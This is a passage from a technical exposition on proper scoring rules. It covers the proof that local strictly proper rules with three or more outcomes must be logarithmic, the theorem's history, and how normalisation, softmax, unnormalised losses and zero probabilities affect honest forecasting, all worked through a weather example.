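John McCarthy announced the uniqueness theorem in 1956 in a short paper, *Measures of the Value of Information*. Aczél and Ostrowski note that he credited Gleason but gave no proof, and that he omitted the requirement of more than two outcomes, without which the theorem is false. Their counterexample is the payoff $2x - x^2$, which equals one minus the squared loss $(1 - x)^2$.

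McCarthy (1981) recalled the paper in a letter to the economist Martin Shubik. The paper was about how to pay a weatherman so that he would state his real probabilities, and how to motivate him to run the experiments his customer would want. According to the letter, Gleason had pointed out an error that affected the case of "just two possible weathers", but McCarthy had lost interest by then and "never understood exactly what was at issue". The error was presumably the missing condition. Aczél and Ostrowski say that Gleason later sent one of them a proof of the correct theorem.

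Some summaries still omit the condition that there must be at least three outcomes. *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* states that every scoring rule that is both proper and local is equivalent to the logarithmic score, without mentioning the number of outcomes. The omission doesn't matter there, because a language model chooses each word or word fragment from a large vocabulary. *A review of predictive uncertainty estimation with machine learning* (2022) similarly calls the log score "the only proper scoring rule that is local". Applied to a yes-or-no forecast, that claim would imply that the Brier score is either improper or non-local, but with two outcomes it is both proper and local.

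The abstract of McCutcheon's paper describes the logarithmic rule as the only proper one of its kind, without restricting the number of outcomes. He does quote the restriction from Shuford and colleagues in the body of the paper, and he warns in the appendix that his own theorem has no two-outcome version. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) includes the restriction in the same sentence as the claim, limiting it to cases with "more than two possible options".

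### A proof that starts from two outcomes

In *Entropy-Regularized Inference*, Polson and Zantedeschi make the omission inside a proof, where it matters more. They derive the logarithm from locality, strict propriety and a third axiom, aggregation coherence, which requires a forecast made in stages to receive the same total score as one made all at once. Suppose the forecaster first gives probability 0.5 to the day not being dry, and then gives snow probability 0.6 if it isn't. If it snows, her log losses are 0.693 and 0.511, which add up to 1.204, the loss for giving snow 0.3 directly.

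The faulty step is in their appendix, as it stood in February 2026. They conclude from the two-outcome equation that the slope of the score must be a constant divided by $x$. This does not follow, because every loss in the table satisfies the same equation. The Introduction to Machine Learning lecture slides *Proper Scoring Rules* also derive the equation, but present the logarithm as "one natural solution" and the squared loss as a second.

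The third axiom rescues the conclusion. For a smooth local loss it requires

$$f(rt) = f(r) + f(t) + C$$

for all $r$ and $t$ between 0 and 1, with a fixed constant $C$. Differentiate both sides with respect to $r$ and multiply by $r$:

$$rt\, f'(rt) = r f'(r).$$

Any positive number below $r$ can be written as $rt$ for some $t$, so $x f'(x)$ has the same value everywhere, and $f$ is a logarithm plus a constant. The squared loss violates the axiom because $C$ would have to vary with $r$ and $t$. With $r = 0.5$ and $t = 0.6$, the loss is 0.49 for the direct forecast and 0.41 for the staged one, so $C$ would have to be 0.08. With $r = t = 0.5$, $C$ would have to be 0.0625.

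Polson and Zantedeschi do not make this argument. They substitute the logarithm into the equation to confirm that it is a solution, then rely on continuity and the faulty first step to rule out others. In the corrected proof, locality and aggregation coherence produce the logarithm, and strict propriety only fixes the sign of its coefficient. The corrected proof still needs a third outcome, because a yes-or-no forecast cannot be divided into two informative stages. But with three or more outcomes, locality and strict propriety are enough without aggregation coherence.

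We can check a claimed proof that propriety and locality imply the logarithm by substituting $f(x) = (1 - x)^2$ for the unknown function in each step. This loss is local and strictly proper for two outcomes, so a valid proof must contain a step that it fails, and that step must use a third outcome or an extra assumption. In McCutcheon's proof, that step is the equation $p_1 f'(p_1) = p_3 f'(p_3)$, which the squared loss fails in the weather example. In Polson and Zantedeschi's first step, the squared loss satisfies the two-outcome equation, where both sides equal −0.42 at $x = 0.3$. It fails only at the next line, which begins with "hence" and uses no new assumption.

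## The result without assuming a smooth loss

The multiplier argument differentiates $f$, so it does not cover losses with jumps or corners. Such losses can easily arise in practice, for example if a website rounds log loss to one decimal place. The rounded loss is a step function, with a jump wherever $-\ln x$ passes 0.05, 0.15, 0.25 and so on. In the weather example, an honest forecaster has rounded losses of 0.7, 1.2 and 1.6, and an expected loss of 1.03. If she reports $(0.48, 0.32, 0.20)$ instead, her losses for dry and rain stay the same but her loss for snow drops to 1.1, which lowers her expected loss to 1.00. Rounding therefore makes a slightly dishonest report better than the honest one. The smooth derivation cannot rule out that some other irregular function still makes honest reports best.

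Aczél and Ostrowski rule it out with a proof that assumes only that $f(x)$ is a finite number for each $x$ between 0 and 1. They start from the inequality that keeps the expert honest. In the loss form that Csiszár (2008) gives in *Axiomatic Characterizations of Information Measures*, it is

$$\sum_k p_k f(p_k) \;\le\; \sum_k p_k f(q_k)$$

for all truths $p$ and reports $q$ with positive entries. If this holds for one fixed number of outcomes greater than two, then $f(x) = b - c \ln x$ with $c \ge 0$. Any local loss with a jump must therefore fail for some truth.

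### Honesty makes the loss decrease

Let the report differ from the truth in only two outcomes. The other terms are the same on both sides of the inequality and cancel, leaving

$$p_1 f(p_1) + p_2 f(p_2) \;\le\; p_1 f(q_1) + p_2 f(q_2),$$

where $p_1 + p_2 = q_1 + q_2$. The inequality has to hold for every truth, so $p$ and $q$ can swap roles:

$$q_1 f(q_1) + q_2 f(q_2) \;\le\; q_1 f(p_1) + q_2 f(p_2).$$

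A forecaster who believes $p$ must not gain by reporting $q$, and one who believes $q$ must not gain by reporting $p$.

Suppose $q_1$ is larger than $p_1$, so that $q_2$ is smaller than $p_2$. Write $A = f(q_1) - f(p_1)$ and $B = f(p_2) - f(q_2)$. Each is the change in $f$ from a smaller probability to a larger one. The two inequalities become

$$p_2 B \le p_1 A \quad \text{and} \quad q_1 A \le q_2 B.$$

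In the weather example, for the distributions $(0.5, 0.3, 0.2)$ and $(0.6, 0.2, 0.2)$, the first inequality gives $B \le 1.67A$ and the second gives $3A \le B$. Hence $3A \le 1.67A$, which is impossible if $A$ is positive. So $f(0.6)$ cannot exceed $f(0.5)$.

For the general case, multiply the first inequality by $q_2$ and the second by $p_2$. Combining them gives

$$p_2 q_1 A \;\le\; p_1 q_2 A.$$

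Since $p_2 q_1$ is larger than $p_1 q_2$, $A$ cannot be positive. This holds for any two probabilities $p_1 < q_1$, because we can choose $q_2$ small enough to leave some probability for the remaining outcomes. So $f$ never increases. Under strict propriety the inequalities are strict, so $f$ always decreases.

So far the argument would work with two outcomes as well. The third outcome matters in the next step.

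### From one smooth point to every point

By a standard theorem of Lebesgue's, a function that never increases has a derivative almost everywhere, even if it has infinitely many jumps. "Almost everywhere" means that intervals of arbitrarily small total length can cover all the exceptions. Every interval, however short, therefore contains points where $f$ has a derivative.

To spread this to the remaining points, we need to look at each side of a point separately. For a small positive $\delta$, define

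$$R_\delta(x) = \frac{f(x + \delta) - f(x)}{\delta}, \qquad L_\delta(x) = \frac{f(x) - f(x - \delta)}{\delta}.$$

These are the average slopes of $f$ just to the right and just to the left of $x$. If $R_\delta(x)$ has a finite limit as $\delta$ shrinks to zero, that limit is the right-hand derivative. The left-hand derivative is the corresponding limit of $L_\delta(x)$. The function is differentiable at $x$ when both one-sided derivatives exist and are equal, whereas at a corner they exist but differ.

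Now take two probabilities $x$ and $r$ with $x + r < 1$. A forecaster who believes $x$ and $r$ must not gain by moving $\delta$ from the second outcome to the first. One who believes $x + \delta$ and $r - \delta$ must not gain by moving it back. These two conditions are

$$r L_\delta(r) \le x R_\delta(x) \quad \text{and} \quad (x + \delta) R_\delta(x) \le (r - \delta) L_\delta(r),$$

and together they put $R_\delta(x)$ between two bounds:

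$$\frac{r}{x}\, L_\delta(r) \;\le\; R_\delta(x) \;\le\; \frac{r - \delta}{x + \delta}\, L_\delta(r).$$

Suppose $f$ has a derivative at $r$. As $\delta$ shrinks, both bounds approach $r f'(r)/x$, so $R_\delta(x)$ does too. The right-hand derivative at $x$ therefore exists, although we assumed nothing about how $f$ behaves near $x$.

For example, suppose $f$ agrees with log loss near $r = 0.3$, and take $x = 0.5$. With $\delta = 0.01$, the bounds on the slope of $f$ just above 0.5 are −2.034 and −1.928. With $\delta = 0.001$, they are −2.003 and −1.993. As $\delta$ shrinks, the bounds converge to −2, the slope of $-\ln x$ at 0.5, even though we calculate them only from values of $f$ near 0.3.

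Moving $\delta$ from $x$ to $r$ instead gives bounds on the left-hand side:

$$\frac{r + \delta}{x - \delta}\, R_\delta(r) \;\le\; L_\delta(x) \;\le\; \frac{r}{x}\, R_\delta(r).$$

These also approach $r f'(r)/x$. So the two one-sided derivatives at $x$ are equal, $f$ has an ordinary derivative there, and

$$x f'(x) = r f'(r).$$

The argument from one smooth point $r$ applies to every $x$ below $1 - r$. For $x = 0.99$, we need a smooth point below 0.01, which exists because every interval contains smooth points. Any two smooth points this small have the same value of $x f'(x)$, because they add up to less than one. Hence $x f'(x)$ equals a constant $-c$ throughout the interval from 0 to 1, and $f(x) = b - c \ln x$ follows as before. We don't need to check the curvature this time, because $f$ never increases and so $c$ cannot be negative.

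Aczél and Ostrowski use Dini derivatives in this argument. These are the largest and smallest limiting values of the average slope on each side of a point. Dini derivatives always exist but may be infinite, and Aczél and Ostrowski prove that here all four are finite and equal.

The same algebra works if dry, snow and rain each have their own function; $A$ and $B$ then measure changes in two different functions. The argument therefore covers the theorem as stated at the start, which allowed a different function for each outcome and did not assume smoothness.

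With three or more outcomes, a local loss that makes honest reports best has to be smooth, so the logarithm does not come from the calculus used in the earlier derivation. Other routes to the logarithm often need a regularity assumption. Csiszár surveys derivations of Shannon entropy from a rule for splitting one outcome into two, which assume continuity, integrability, measurability or boundedness. The equation $f(rt) = f(r) + f(t) + C$, used in the last section to repair the two-outcome proof, also has solutions that are not logarithms. The honesty inequality rules these out because they rise and fall in every interval, while the inequality forces $f$ never to increase.

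### Who removed the assumption

Aczél conjectured in 1968 that the theorem did not need differentiability. According to a book by Aczél and Daróczy that Csiszár cites, the first fully general published proof was in Fischer's *On the Inequality ∑pᵢf(pᵢ) ≥ ∑pᵢf(qᵢ)* (1972). Alfréd Rényi wrote a modified version of Fischer's proof but died without publishing it. Aczél and Ostrowski wanted to publish Rényi's "elegant proof" and shortened it in two different ways. They also used weaker assumptions than Rényi, who had assumed that honest reports were best for two outcomes as well as for some larger number. Gleason's proof was later than Fischer's and Rényi's but independent of them. Aczél and Ostrowski found it similar in many respects, though longer.

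The proof above is the first of two versions. The second avoids Lebesgue's theorem. It shows that $x$ times a one-sided slope is constant, then rules out an infinite constant. If the slope were minus infinity everywhere, $f$ would fall faster than any straight line, and the difference between $f(1/4)$ and $f(3/4)$ would exceed every finite number. The proof finishes with Scheeffer's theorem, published in 1884, that two continuous functions with the same finite one-sided slope throughout an interval differ by a constant.

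Walter (1976) found a still simpler second step, in *Remark on a Paper by Aczel and Ostrowski*. He uses the fact that the average slope over an interval is the mean of the average slopes over equal pieces of it. Let $Q$ be the average slope of $f$ from $s$ to $t$, with $x + t < 1$. If we apply the two inequalities to each piece and let the pieces shrink, we find that the right-hand slope at $x$ lies between $tQ/x$ and $sQ/x$. For log loss with $s = 0.29$, $t = 0.30$ and $x = 0.5$, these bounds are −2.034 and −1.966. Moving $s$ towards $t$ closes the gap between them. An average slope exists whether or not $f$ is smooth, so Walter doesn't need to find a smooth point first.

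### Infinite losses and more than three outcomes

McCutcheon proved another version in 2019 without citing Fischer or Aczél and Ostrowski, who had already removed the differentiability condition for finite losses. Unlike theirs, his theorem allows infinite losses and zero probabilities. He assumes that $f$ is strictly decreasing on $[0,1]$ and that $f(1) = 0$. If the honest report is the only best report for every true distribution over three outcomes, then $f$ is differentiable between 0 and 1, and by the argument for smooth losses it is a positive multiple of $-\ln x$.

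A strictly decreasing loss can be infinite only at zero, because if $f(0.1)$ were infinite, $f(0.05)$ would have to be larger. So allowing infinite values matters only when a forecaster gave zero probability to what happened. Her loss must then be infinite, because $f(0)$ must exceed $-c \ln x$ for every positive $x$.

McCutcheon first shows that $f$ has a left-hand and a right-hand derivative at every point. He then proves that $x$ times the right-hand derivative at $x$ equals $y$ times the left-hand derivative at $y$ whenever $x + y < 1$. Setting $y = x$ shows that $f$ has no corner at any $x$ below one half. For example, true distributions that give two outcomes probability 0.4 each rule out a corner at 0.4. For larger $x$, he compares both one-sided derivatives at $x$ with the derivative at a small $y$.

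McCutcheon extends the result from three outcomes to four using the convention that zero times infinity is zero. In the weather example, the fourth outcome could be hail, with a true probability of zero. A forecaster who gives hail zero probability would have an infinite loss if it hailed, but under the convention this adds nothing to her expected loss. Reports that give hail zero probability therefore have the same expected losses as in the three-outcome problem. So if honesty is best with four outcomes, it is also best with three, and the three-outcome theorem applies. The same reduction works for five or more. Aczél and Ostrowski cannot use it because they require every probability to be positive, but they don't need it because their proof holds all the other outcomes fixed, however many there are.

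### A discontinuous loss that works for two outcomes

With two outcomes, even continuity is unnecessary. McCutcheon gives this example:

$$f(x) = \begin{cases} 3 + (1 - x)^2 & \text{if } 0 \le x < 1/3, \\ 1 + (1 - x)^2 & \text{if } 1/3 \le x \le 2/3, \\ (1 - x)^2 & \text{if } 2/3 < x \le 1. \end{cases}$$

This loss is the squared loss plus a step of height 3, 1 or 0. Let $p$ be the true probability of snow and $q$ the reported one. The squared loss is strictly proper for two outcomes, so its expected value is smallest only at $q = p$. The steps add the following amounts to the expected loss.

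| Reported probability of snow | Step if it snows | Step if it does not | Expected step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | 3 | 0 | $3p$ |
| From 1/3 to 2/3 | 1 | 1 | $1$ |
| Above 2/3 | 0 | 3 | $3(1 - p)$ |

The smallest entry in the last column is $3p$ if $p$ is below 1/3, 1 if $p$ is between 1/3 and 2/3, and $3(1 - p)$ if $p$ is above 2/3. In each case the honest report falls in the row with the smallest expected step, so it minimises that part of the expected loss as well as the squared part. No other report minimises the squared part, so the honest report is the only best one. With a true probability of 0.3, the expected loss is 1.11 for the honest report, 1.12 for a report of 0.2 and 1.22 for a report of 0.4.

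The loss drops by 2 at 1/3 and by 1 at 2/3, so the probability times the drop is 2/3 at both steps. This is the discontinuous counterpart of the symmetry condition for smooth two-outcome losses. A forecaster who believes snow has a 33% chance might report 34% to get past the first step. That lowers her expected loss by 0.33 × 2 = 0.66, but it also moves her reported probability of no snow from 67% to 66%, below the step at 2/3, which raises her expected loss by 0.67 × 1 = 0.67.

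With a third outcome, she can avoid the penalty. Suppose the true probabilities are 0.50 for dry, 0.33 for snow and 0.17 for rain, and she moves 0.01 from dry to snow. She crosses only the step at 1/3, which still lowers her expected loss by 0.66, while the squared part raises it by less than 0.001. To remove the incentive, the designer would have to add a matching drop at 0.50. But the outcome she takes probability from could have any true probability below 2/3, so the loss would need a drop of at least 1 at every such point. The drops between 0.1 and 0.2 alone would have an infinite sum.

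## Normalisation: what happens if the reports need not sum to one

Every argument so far has involved moving probability from one outcome to another, which keeps the total at one. Suppose instead that the weather forecaster may write down any three numbers between 0 and 1. Under log loss, her best report is $(1, 1, 1)$, which gives a loss of zero whether the day is dry, snowy or rainy. If she may also write numbers above 1, she has no best report, because she can always lower her loss by writing larger numbers. Her loss on every kind of day is −2.303 if she reports $(10, 10, 10)$ and −4.605 if she reports $(100, 100, 100)$, and it keeps falling without limit.

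*An Objective Bayesian's bedtime story* (Landes 2013), a set of slides on joint work with Jon Williamson, illustrates the same problem with a person who fully believes every proposition and so has no loss whatever happens. Landes says every local strictly proper rule has this problem when beliefs don't have to be probabilities.

The proof that log loss is strictly proper used the constraint in its last step. It showed that

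$$\sum_i p_i \ln \frac{q_i}{p_i} \;\le\; \sum_i q_i - \sum_i p_i,$$

and the right side was zero because both lists summed to one. For the report $(1, 1, 1)$ the right side is 2, which leaves room for the report to beat the honest one, and it does so by 1.030. If the reported numbers total less than one, the right side is negative and the report must do worse than the honest one. A scheme can therefore simply cap the total at one, since the forecaster gains nothing by leaving some of it unused.

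### No local loss works without a constraint

Replacing the logarithm with another local loss does not help. With no constraint, the forecaster can change $q_1$ and leave the other numbers alone, and only the term $p_1 f(q_1)$ of her expected loss changes. For the honest report to be best, the slope of that term must be zero at $q_1 = p_1$:

$$p_1 f'(p_1) = 0.$$

This has to hold for every true distribution, so $f'$ is zero everywhere between 0 and 1 and $f$ is constant. Without the constraint, each product $p_i f'(p_i)$ has to be zero, not just equal to the others.

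The conclusion does not need a smooth $f$. If the true chance of a dry day is 0.5, $f$ must take its lowest value at 0.5, and if the chance is 0.6, it must take its lowest value at 0.6. So $f(0.5) = f(0.6)$, and since the same holds for any other pair of probabilities, $f$ is constant. Giving each outcome its own function does not help, because the argument applies to each outcome separately. Recovering the true probabilities therefore requires either restricting the reports or letting the loss depend on more than one of the reported numbers.

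### Totals other than one

Suppose the numbers must add up to some total $T$. For log loss, the multiplier equations make $p_i / q_i$ equal to the same number $\lambda$ for every outcome, so $q_i = p_i / \lambda$. Adding over the outcomes gives $T = 1/\lambda$, and hence

$$q_i = T p_i.$$

A forecaster who has to give percentages will report $(50, 30, 20)$. Her expected loss is $1.030 - \ln 100 = -3.576$. The minus sign does not matter, because requiring this total shifts the loss of every report by the same amount. The multiplier, $1/T$, is the rate at which her best expected loss falls as the permitted total $T$ rises. Near a total of one, raising the total by 0.01 lowers that loss by about 0.01.

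The weights in the average may also fail to sum to one. Suppose a record of 90 days has 45 dry, 27 snowy and 18 rainy ones, and a statistician looks for the single report with the lowest total log loss over the record,

$$-45 \ln q_1 - 27 \ln q_2 - 18 \ln q_3,$$

with $q_1 + q_2 + q_3 = 1$. As with the doubled loss for snow, each $q_i$ comes out proportional to its weight, here the count, which gives $(0.5, 0.3, 0.2)$. A record ten times as long with the same proportions would give the same report.

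### Building the constraint into the report

Many programs let the forecaster, or a neural network, produce any three real numbers $z_1, z_2, z_3$ and turn them into probabilities with the *softmax* function:

$$q_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{e^{z_1} + e^{z_2} + e^{z_3}}.$$

The results are positive and sum to one whatever the $z$'s are. If outcome $i$ happens, the log loss is

$$-z_i + \ln \left( e^{z_1} + e^{z_2} + e^{z_3} \right).$$

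As $z_j$ rises, the second term rises at the rate $q_j$. The first term falls at the rate 1 if outcome $j$ happened and does not change otherwise. Averaged over the outcomes, the slope of the expected loss in $z_j$ is

$$q_j - p_j.$$

All three slopes are zero only when $q = p$, and that point is the minimum because the loss is convex in the $z$'s.

Suppose a program starts with $z = (0, 0, 0)$, which gives each outcome a probability of 1/3. The slopes are −0.167 for dry, 0.033 for snow and 0.133 for rain. Subtracting them from the $z$'s gives probabilities of about $(0.391, 0.320, 0.289)$ and lowers the expected loss from 1.099 to 1.060. Further steps lower the loss towards 1.030. The final $z$'s are not unique, because adding 5 to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged.

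A program can also start with positive weights $\alpha_1, \alpha_2, \alpha_3$ and divide each by their total before taking the logarithm. This is the same calculation with $\alpha_i = e^{z_i}$. Dawid and colleagues write the resulting loss as $-\ln \alpha_i + \ln(\alpha_1 + \alpha_2 + \alpha_3)$, leaving out the scale and constants. It recovers the true probabilities only up to a common factor, since $(5, 3, 2)$ and $(50, 30, 20)$ have the same loss on every kind of day. It is also no longer local in the weights, because a larger weight on rain raises the loss when it snows.

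Dawid and colleagues add that a useful proper rule cannot ignore scale if it depends only on the weight of the observed outcome. If multiplying $\alpha_i$ by any positive number leaves the loss unchanged, the loss cannot depend on $\alpha_i$. Some losses that also depend on the weights of neighbouring outcomes do not need the total.

### Charging for the total

For some models nobody can compute the total. An energy-based model gives every possible image $x$ a weight $e^{-E(x)}$, where a neural network supplies the "energy" $E(x)$. Turning the weights into probabilities means dividing by $Z$, their total over all possible images. The alternative is to leave the report unnormalised and add its total to the loss:

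$$L(q, i) = -\ln q_i + \sum_j q_j.$$

The expected loss now has slope $-p_j / q_j + 1$ in each $q_j$. This slope is zero when $q_j = p_j$, negative below that value and positive above it, so only the honest report minimises the expected loss, even if reports need not sum to one. In the weather example, the honest report has an expected loss of 2.030, compared with 3 for $(1, 1, 1)$.

The added term is the Lagrange multiplier term with the multiplier's value filled in. The designer can set this penalty in advance because the multiplier for log loss is the same whatever the true probabilities are, as the derivation showed. The penalty also has to match the scale of the logarithm. With a penalty of 2 per unit of the reports' total, the slope would be zero at $q_j = p_j / 2$, and the forecaster would report half of each true probability.

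The extra expected loss from reporting $q$ when the truth is $p$ is

$$\sum_i \left( p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i} - p_i + q_i \right),$$

the *generalised Kullback-Leibler divergence*. The inequality $\ln t \le t - 1$ makes each term of the sum non-negative by itself, whatever the two lists add up to. If both sum to one, the last two parts cancel and the ordinary Kullback-Leibler divergence remains.

Barthelmé and Chopin (2014), in *The Poisson transform for unnormalised statistical models*, give this loss a statistical meaning. Suppose the statistician with the record of 90 days treats the numbers of dry, snowy and rainy days as three independent Poisson counts, with means $90q_1$, $90q_2$ and $90q_3$. This model does not fix the number of days in advance. Its log-likelihood is

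$$45 \ln q_1 + 27 \ln q_2 + 18 \ln q_3 - 90\,(q_1 + q_2 + q_3)$$

plus a constant, which is minus the total of the new loss over the record. Barthelmé and Chopin prove that a model with unnormalised weights and a free scaling constant gives the same parameter estimates this way as ordinary maximum likelihood, with the same confidence intervals. The best scaling constant also makes the weights sum to one.

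Senetaire, Jeha and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Energy-Based Models by Self-normalising the Likelihood*, reach the same loss by rewriting the logarithm of the total:

$$\ln Z = \min_b \left( Z e^{-b} + b - 1 \right).$$

The bracket has slope $1 - Z e^{-b}$ in $b$, so its minimum is at $b = \ln Z$. For the weights $(5, 3, 2)$, where $Z = 10$, the bracket is 9 at $b = 0$, 2.353 at $b = 2$ and 2.303 at $b = \ln 10$. Senetaire and colleagues replace $\ln Z$ with the bracket and train $b$ together with the network. An average over random samples gives an unbiased estimate of $Z$, but the logarithm of that average is a biased estimate of $\ln Z$. The bracket avoids this bias because it contains $Z$ without a logarithm. At the training optimum, $b$ equals $\ln Z$.

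*An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) still lists learning $\ln Z$ together with the energy as an alternative to sampling from the model. In a conditional model, each input has its own total $Z$, so a second network has to learn how $\ln Z$ varies with the input. Barthelmé and Chopin note that some earlier researchers ignored these totals to save computing time, and that in general the estimates then fail to converge.

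### Scoring each outcome as its own question

The remaining repair splits the forecast into three yes-or-no questions, as the Brier score does, but adds up log losses instead of squared ones. If outcome $i$ happens, the loss is

$$-\ln q_i - \sum_{j \ne i} \ln(1 - q_j).$$

The expected loss splits into one part per question, $-p_j \ln q_j - (1 - p_j) \ln(1 - q_j)$. Each part is an ordinary two-outcome log loss and has its minimum at $q_j = p_j$. The three reports that minimise the loss therefore sum to one, because the true probabilities do. The Brier score also recovers the true probabilities without a constraint, because it splits into separate parts in the same way.

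Lad and Sanfilippo (2018), in *Scoring Alternative Forecast Distributions*, call this the total log score. They consider the plain log score incomplete because it ignores the probabilities of the outcomes that did not happen. In the weather example, the honest forecaster's expected loss is 1.804, of which 1.030 is the entropy. The other 0.775 comes from the outcomes that do not happen, and they call it the extropy.

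Under this loss, a forecaster can tell that a report with the wrong total is a mistake before she knows the weather. If she gives 0.5 to each of the three outcomes, her loss is 2.079 whatever the weather, whereas reporting $(1/3, 1/3, 1/3)$ would always give 1.910. Under plain log loss, the same two reports give 0.693 and 1.099, so the one with the wrong total does better.

Predd, Seiringer and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, prove that this holds for any list of events, even overlapping ones, when each is scored with a continuous, strictly proper yes-or-no rule. If a report violates the laws of probability, some report that satisfies them has a smaller total loss whatever happens. When a report already satisfies those laws, every other report has a larger total loss in at least one case.

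### Pettigrew's enhanced log score

Philosophers use results of this kind to argue for *probabilism*, the view that degrees of belief ought to obey the laws of probability. They argue that a person whose beliefs break those laws could have had beliefs closer to the truth in every possible case, which gives her a reason to change them. This argument needs a measure of distance from the truth, and plain log loss is unsuitable. Lewis and Fallis (2016), in *Accuracy, conditionalization, and probabilism*, point out that it counts a belief of 1 in a proposition and 1 in its negation as perfectly accurate, so no probabilistic beliefs can score better. With three outcomes, the report $(1, 1, 1)$ beats every probabilistic report that gives each outcome less than 1, so the argument would support full belief in every outcome.

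Event-by-event log loss does support probabilism, but Lewis and Fallis object to it on other grounds. In their example, Tom, Dick or Harry committed a murder, and Tom did it. A detective whose beliefs are $(1/13, 6/13, 6/13)$ rules out Harry and learns nothing else, so her beliefs become $(1/7, 6/7, 0)$. Her loss rises from 3.80 to 3.89, even though she has eliminated an innocent man and raised her belief in Tom's guilt. They concluded that no known measure supported both probabilism and *conditionalization*, the rule that someone who eliminates an outcome should keep the probabilities of the others in their old proportions.

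Pettigrew, in *Updating by minimizing expected inaccuracy*, proposes a measure meant to do both, the *enhanced log score*. *Update on updating* (2020), his follow-up, gives the formula. A belief of strength $x$ has a loss of

$$-\ln x + x \ \text{ if the proposition is true}, \qquad x \ \text{ if it is false}.$$

Summing this loss over the three outcomes gives $-\ln q_i + \sum_j q_j$, which is the log loss plus the sum of the reports. For a single belief $x$ in a proposition with probability $p$, the expected loss is $-p \ln x + x$, which is smallest at $x = p$. The plain log rule adds no penalty for belief in a falsehood, so the expected loss is $-p \ln x$ and the best belief is always 1. In the murder case, the detective's enhanced log score falls from 3.56 to 2.95 when she rules out Harry.

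The argument for probabilism is now a short calculation. Take any positive report with total $T$ and divide it by $T$. The logarithmic part of the loss rises by $\ln T$ and the added total falls from $T$ to 1, so the loss falls by

$$T - 1 - \ln T,$$

which is positive unless $T = 1$. The saving is the same whichever outcome happens. For the forecaster who gave 0.5 to each outcome, it is 0.095.

Pettigrew's theorem concerns how people should revise their beliefs. Suppose the weather forecaster learns that tomorrow will not be dry. She must lower the probability of dry to zero, and she chooses the other two probabilities to minimise expected loss under her old beliefs. With the Brier score, she splits the freed 0.5 equally and gets 0.55 for snow and 0.45 for rain. Conditionalization requires 0.6 and 0.4, which keep the old ratio of 3 to 2, and the enhanced log score gives the same result.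 A zero for dry would make the expected logarithmic loss infinite, so the calculation lets that probability approach zero. Pettigrew proves that, among strictly proper rules that score each belief separately, only the enhanced log score and its rescaled versions always agree with conditionalization. The enhanced log score equals log loss plus one when reports sum to one, so the theorem leads to the logarithm without assuming locality.

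As Pettigrew acknowledges, Landes (2015) had already identified the rule for a different purpose, in *Probabilism, entropies and strictly proper scoring rules*. That paper also defends probabilism, but argues against simply assuming that a measure of inaccuracy is strictly proper.

A week after the first post, Pettigrew partly withdrew his support for the rule. The philosopher Catrin Campbell-Moore had asked what happens if the score also covers combined propositions such as "dry or snow". *Update on updating* works this out for three outcomes and finds that every strictly proper rule gives the same revised beliefs, which differ from those given by conditionalization. In the weather example, those beliefs are again 0.55 and 0.45. The theorem therefore holds only when the score covers just the three basic outcomes.

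The case for probabilism does not depend on that restriction, since Predd and colleagues' result covers overlapping events. According to Pruss (2021), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules*, Nielsen and Pruss generalised the result by showing that the total loss need not be a sum over events, and Pruss then replaced continuity with the weakest condition that suffices. None of these results covers plain log loss, because it is not strictly proper when reports need not be probabilities.

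### Checking a program or a scoring scheme

To find out how a program handles the total, compute the expected loss at a known truth and at multiples of it. Reports that already sum to one cannot reveal the difference. For the weather example, the four versions of log loss give these values:

| Report | Log loss alone | Divided by the total first | Total added | Each outcome scored separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
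| (0.25, 0.15, 0.10) | 1.723 | 1.030 | 2.223 | 2.065 |
| (0.50, 0.30, 0.20) | 1.030 | 1.030 | 2.030 | 1.804 |
| (0.75, 0.45, 0.30) | 0.624 | 1.030 | 2.124 | 2.021 |
| (1, 1, 1) | 0 | 1.099 | 3.000 | infinite |

If the loss keeps falling as the reported numbers grow, as in the first column of losses, another part of the program has to make them sum to one. If multiplying a report by a positive constant doesn't change the loss, the program normalises internally, and the raw numbers have to be divided by their total to give probabilities. In the last two columns, the loss is lowest at the true probabilities, so the program doesn't need to constrain the total.

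A program can also normalise twice. Suppose the forecaster submits probabilities to a function that expects $z$'s and applies softmax to them. Her honest report $(0.5, 0.3, 0.2)$ becomes $(0.391, 0.320, 0.289)$, with an expected loss of 1.060. Her expected loss is lowest, at 1.032, when she submits about $(0.765, 0.235, 0)$, which softmax turns into $(0.487, 0.287, 0.227)$. Honest reporting is no longer optimal because the function applies log loss to the softmax output instead of to the probabilities she submitted.

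A scheme for people should not let a forecaster raise one number without either lowering another or incurring a penalty. If a website gives each answer its own slider and applies log loss only to the winning answer, its users will learn to push every slider to the top. The site can prevent this by capping the total at 100% or by scoring every slider as a yes-or-no question.

The list of answers may also be incomplete. Suppose the true chances are 45% for dry, 27% for snow, 18% for rain and 10% for hail, but the site offers only the first three answers and cancels the question if it hails. The weights in the expected loss then sum to 0.9. If the reports must sum to one, the best report under log loss is $(0.5, 0.3, 0.2)$, which gives the chances of the three answers given that it does not hail.

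## Positivity: zero probabilities, infinite losses and caps

The derivation assumed that every probability was above zero, so that the forecaster could move probability between any two outcomes in either direction. But real forecasts contain zeros. In July the true probabilities of dry, snow and rain might be $(0.6, 0, 0.4)$, and a forecast of zero for snow then adds nothing to the expected log loss. A forecaster may also give zero probability to an outcome that can happen, which makes the expected loss infinite.

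### An outcome that cannot happen

With the July probabilities, the forecaster's expected loss contains the term $0 \times (-\ln q_2)$ for snow. This is zero for every positive $q_2$, and also at $q_2 = 0$ under the convention that zero times infinity is zero.

The multiplier condition needs a small change. If the report gives an outcome zero, the forecaster can only add probability to it, so the best report only has to ensure that adding some does not lower the expected loss. The condition becomes

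$$p_i f'(q_i) = -\lambda \ \text{ if } q_i > 0, \qquad p_i f'(q_i) \ge -\lambda \ \text{ if } q_i = 0.$$

Optimisation textbooks call these the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions. For log loss, the product for snow is 0 at every positive $q_2$, while the product for dry is the negative number $-0.6/q_1$. Because the two cannot be equal, $q_2$ cannot be positive. When $q_2 = 0$, the product for snow only has to satisfy $0 \ge -\lambda$, which it does. Setting the products for dry and rain equal to $-\lambda$ then gives probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, with $\lambda = 1$. Each hundredth of probability that she moves from these outcomes to snow raises her expected loss by about 0.01.

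The proof of strict propriety needs a similar adjustment, because the ratio $q_i / p_i$ has no meaning when $p_i$ is zero. Summing only over the outcomes that can happen gives

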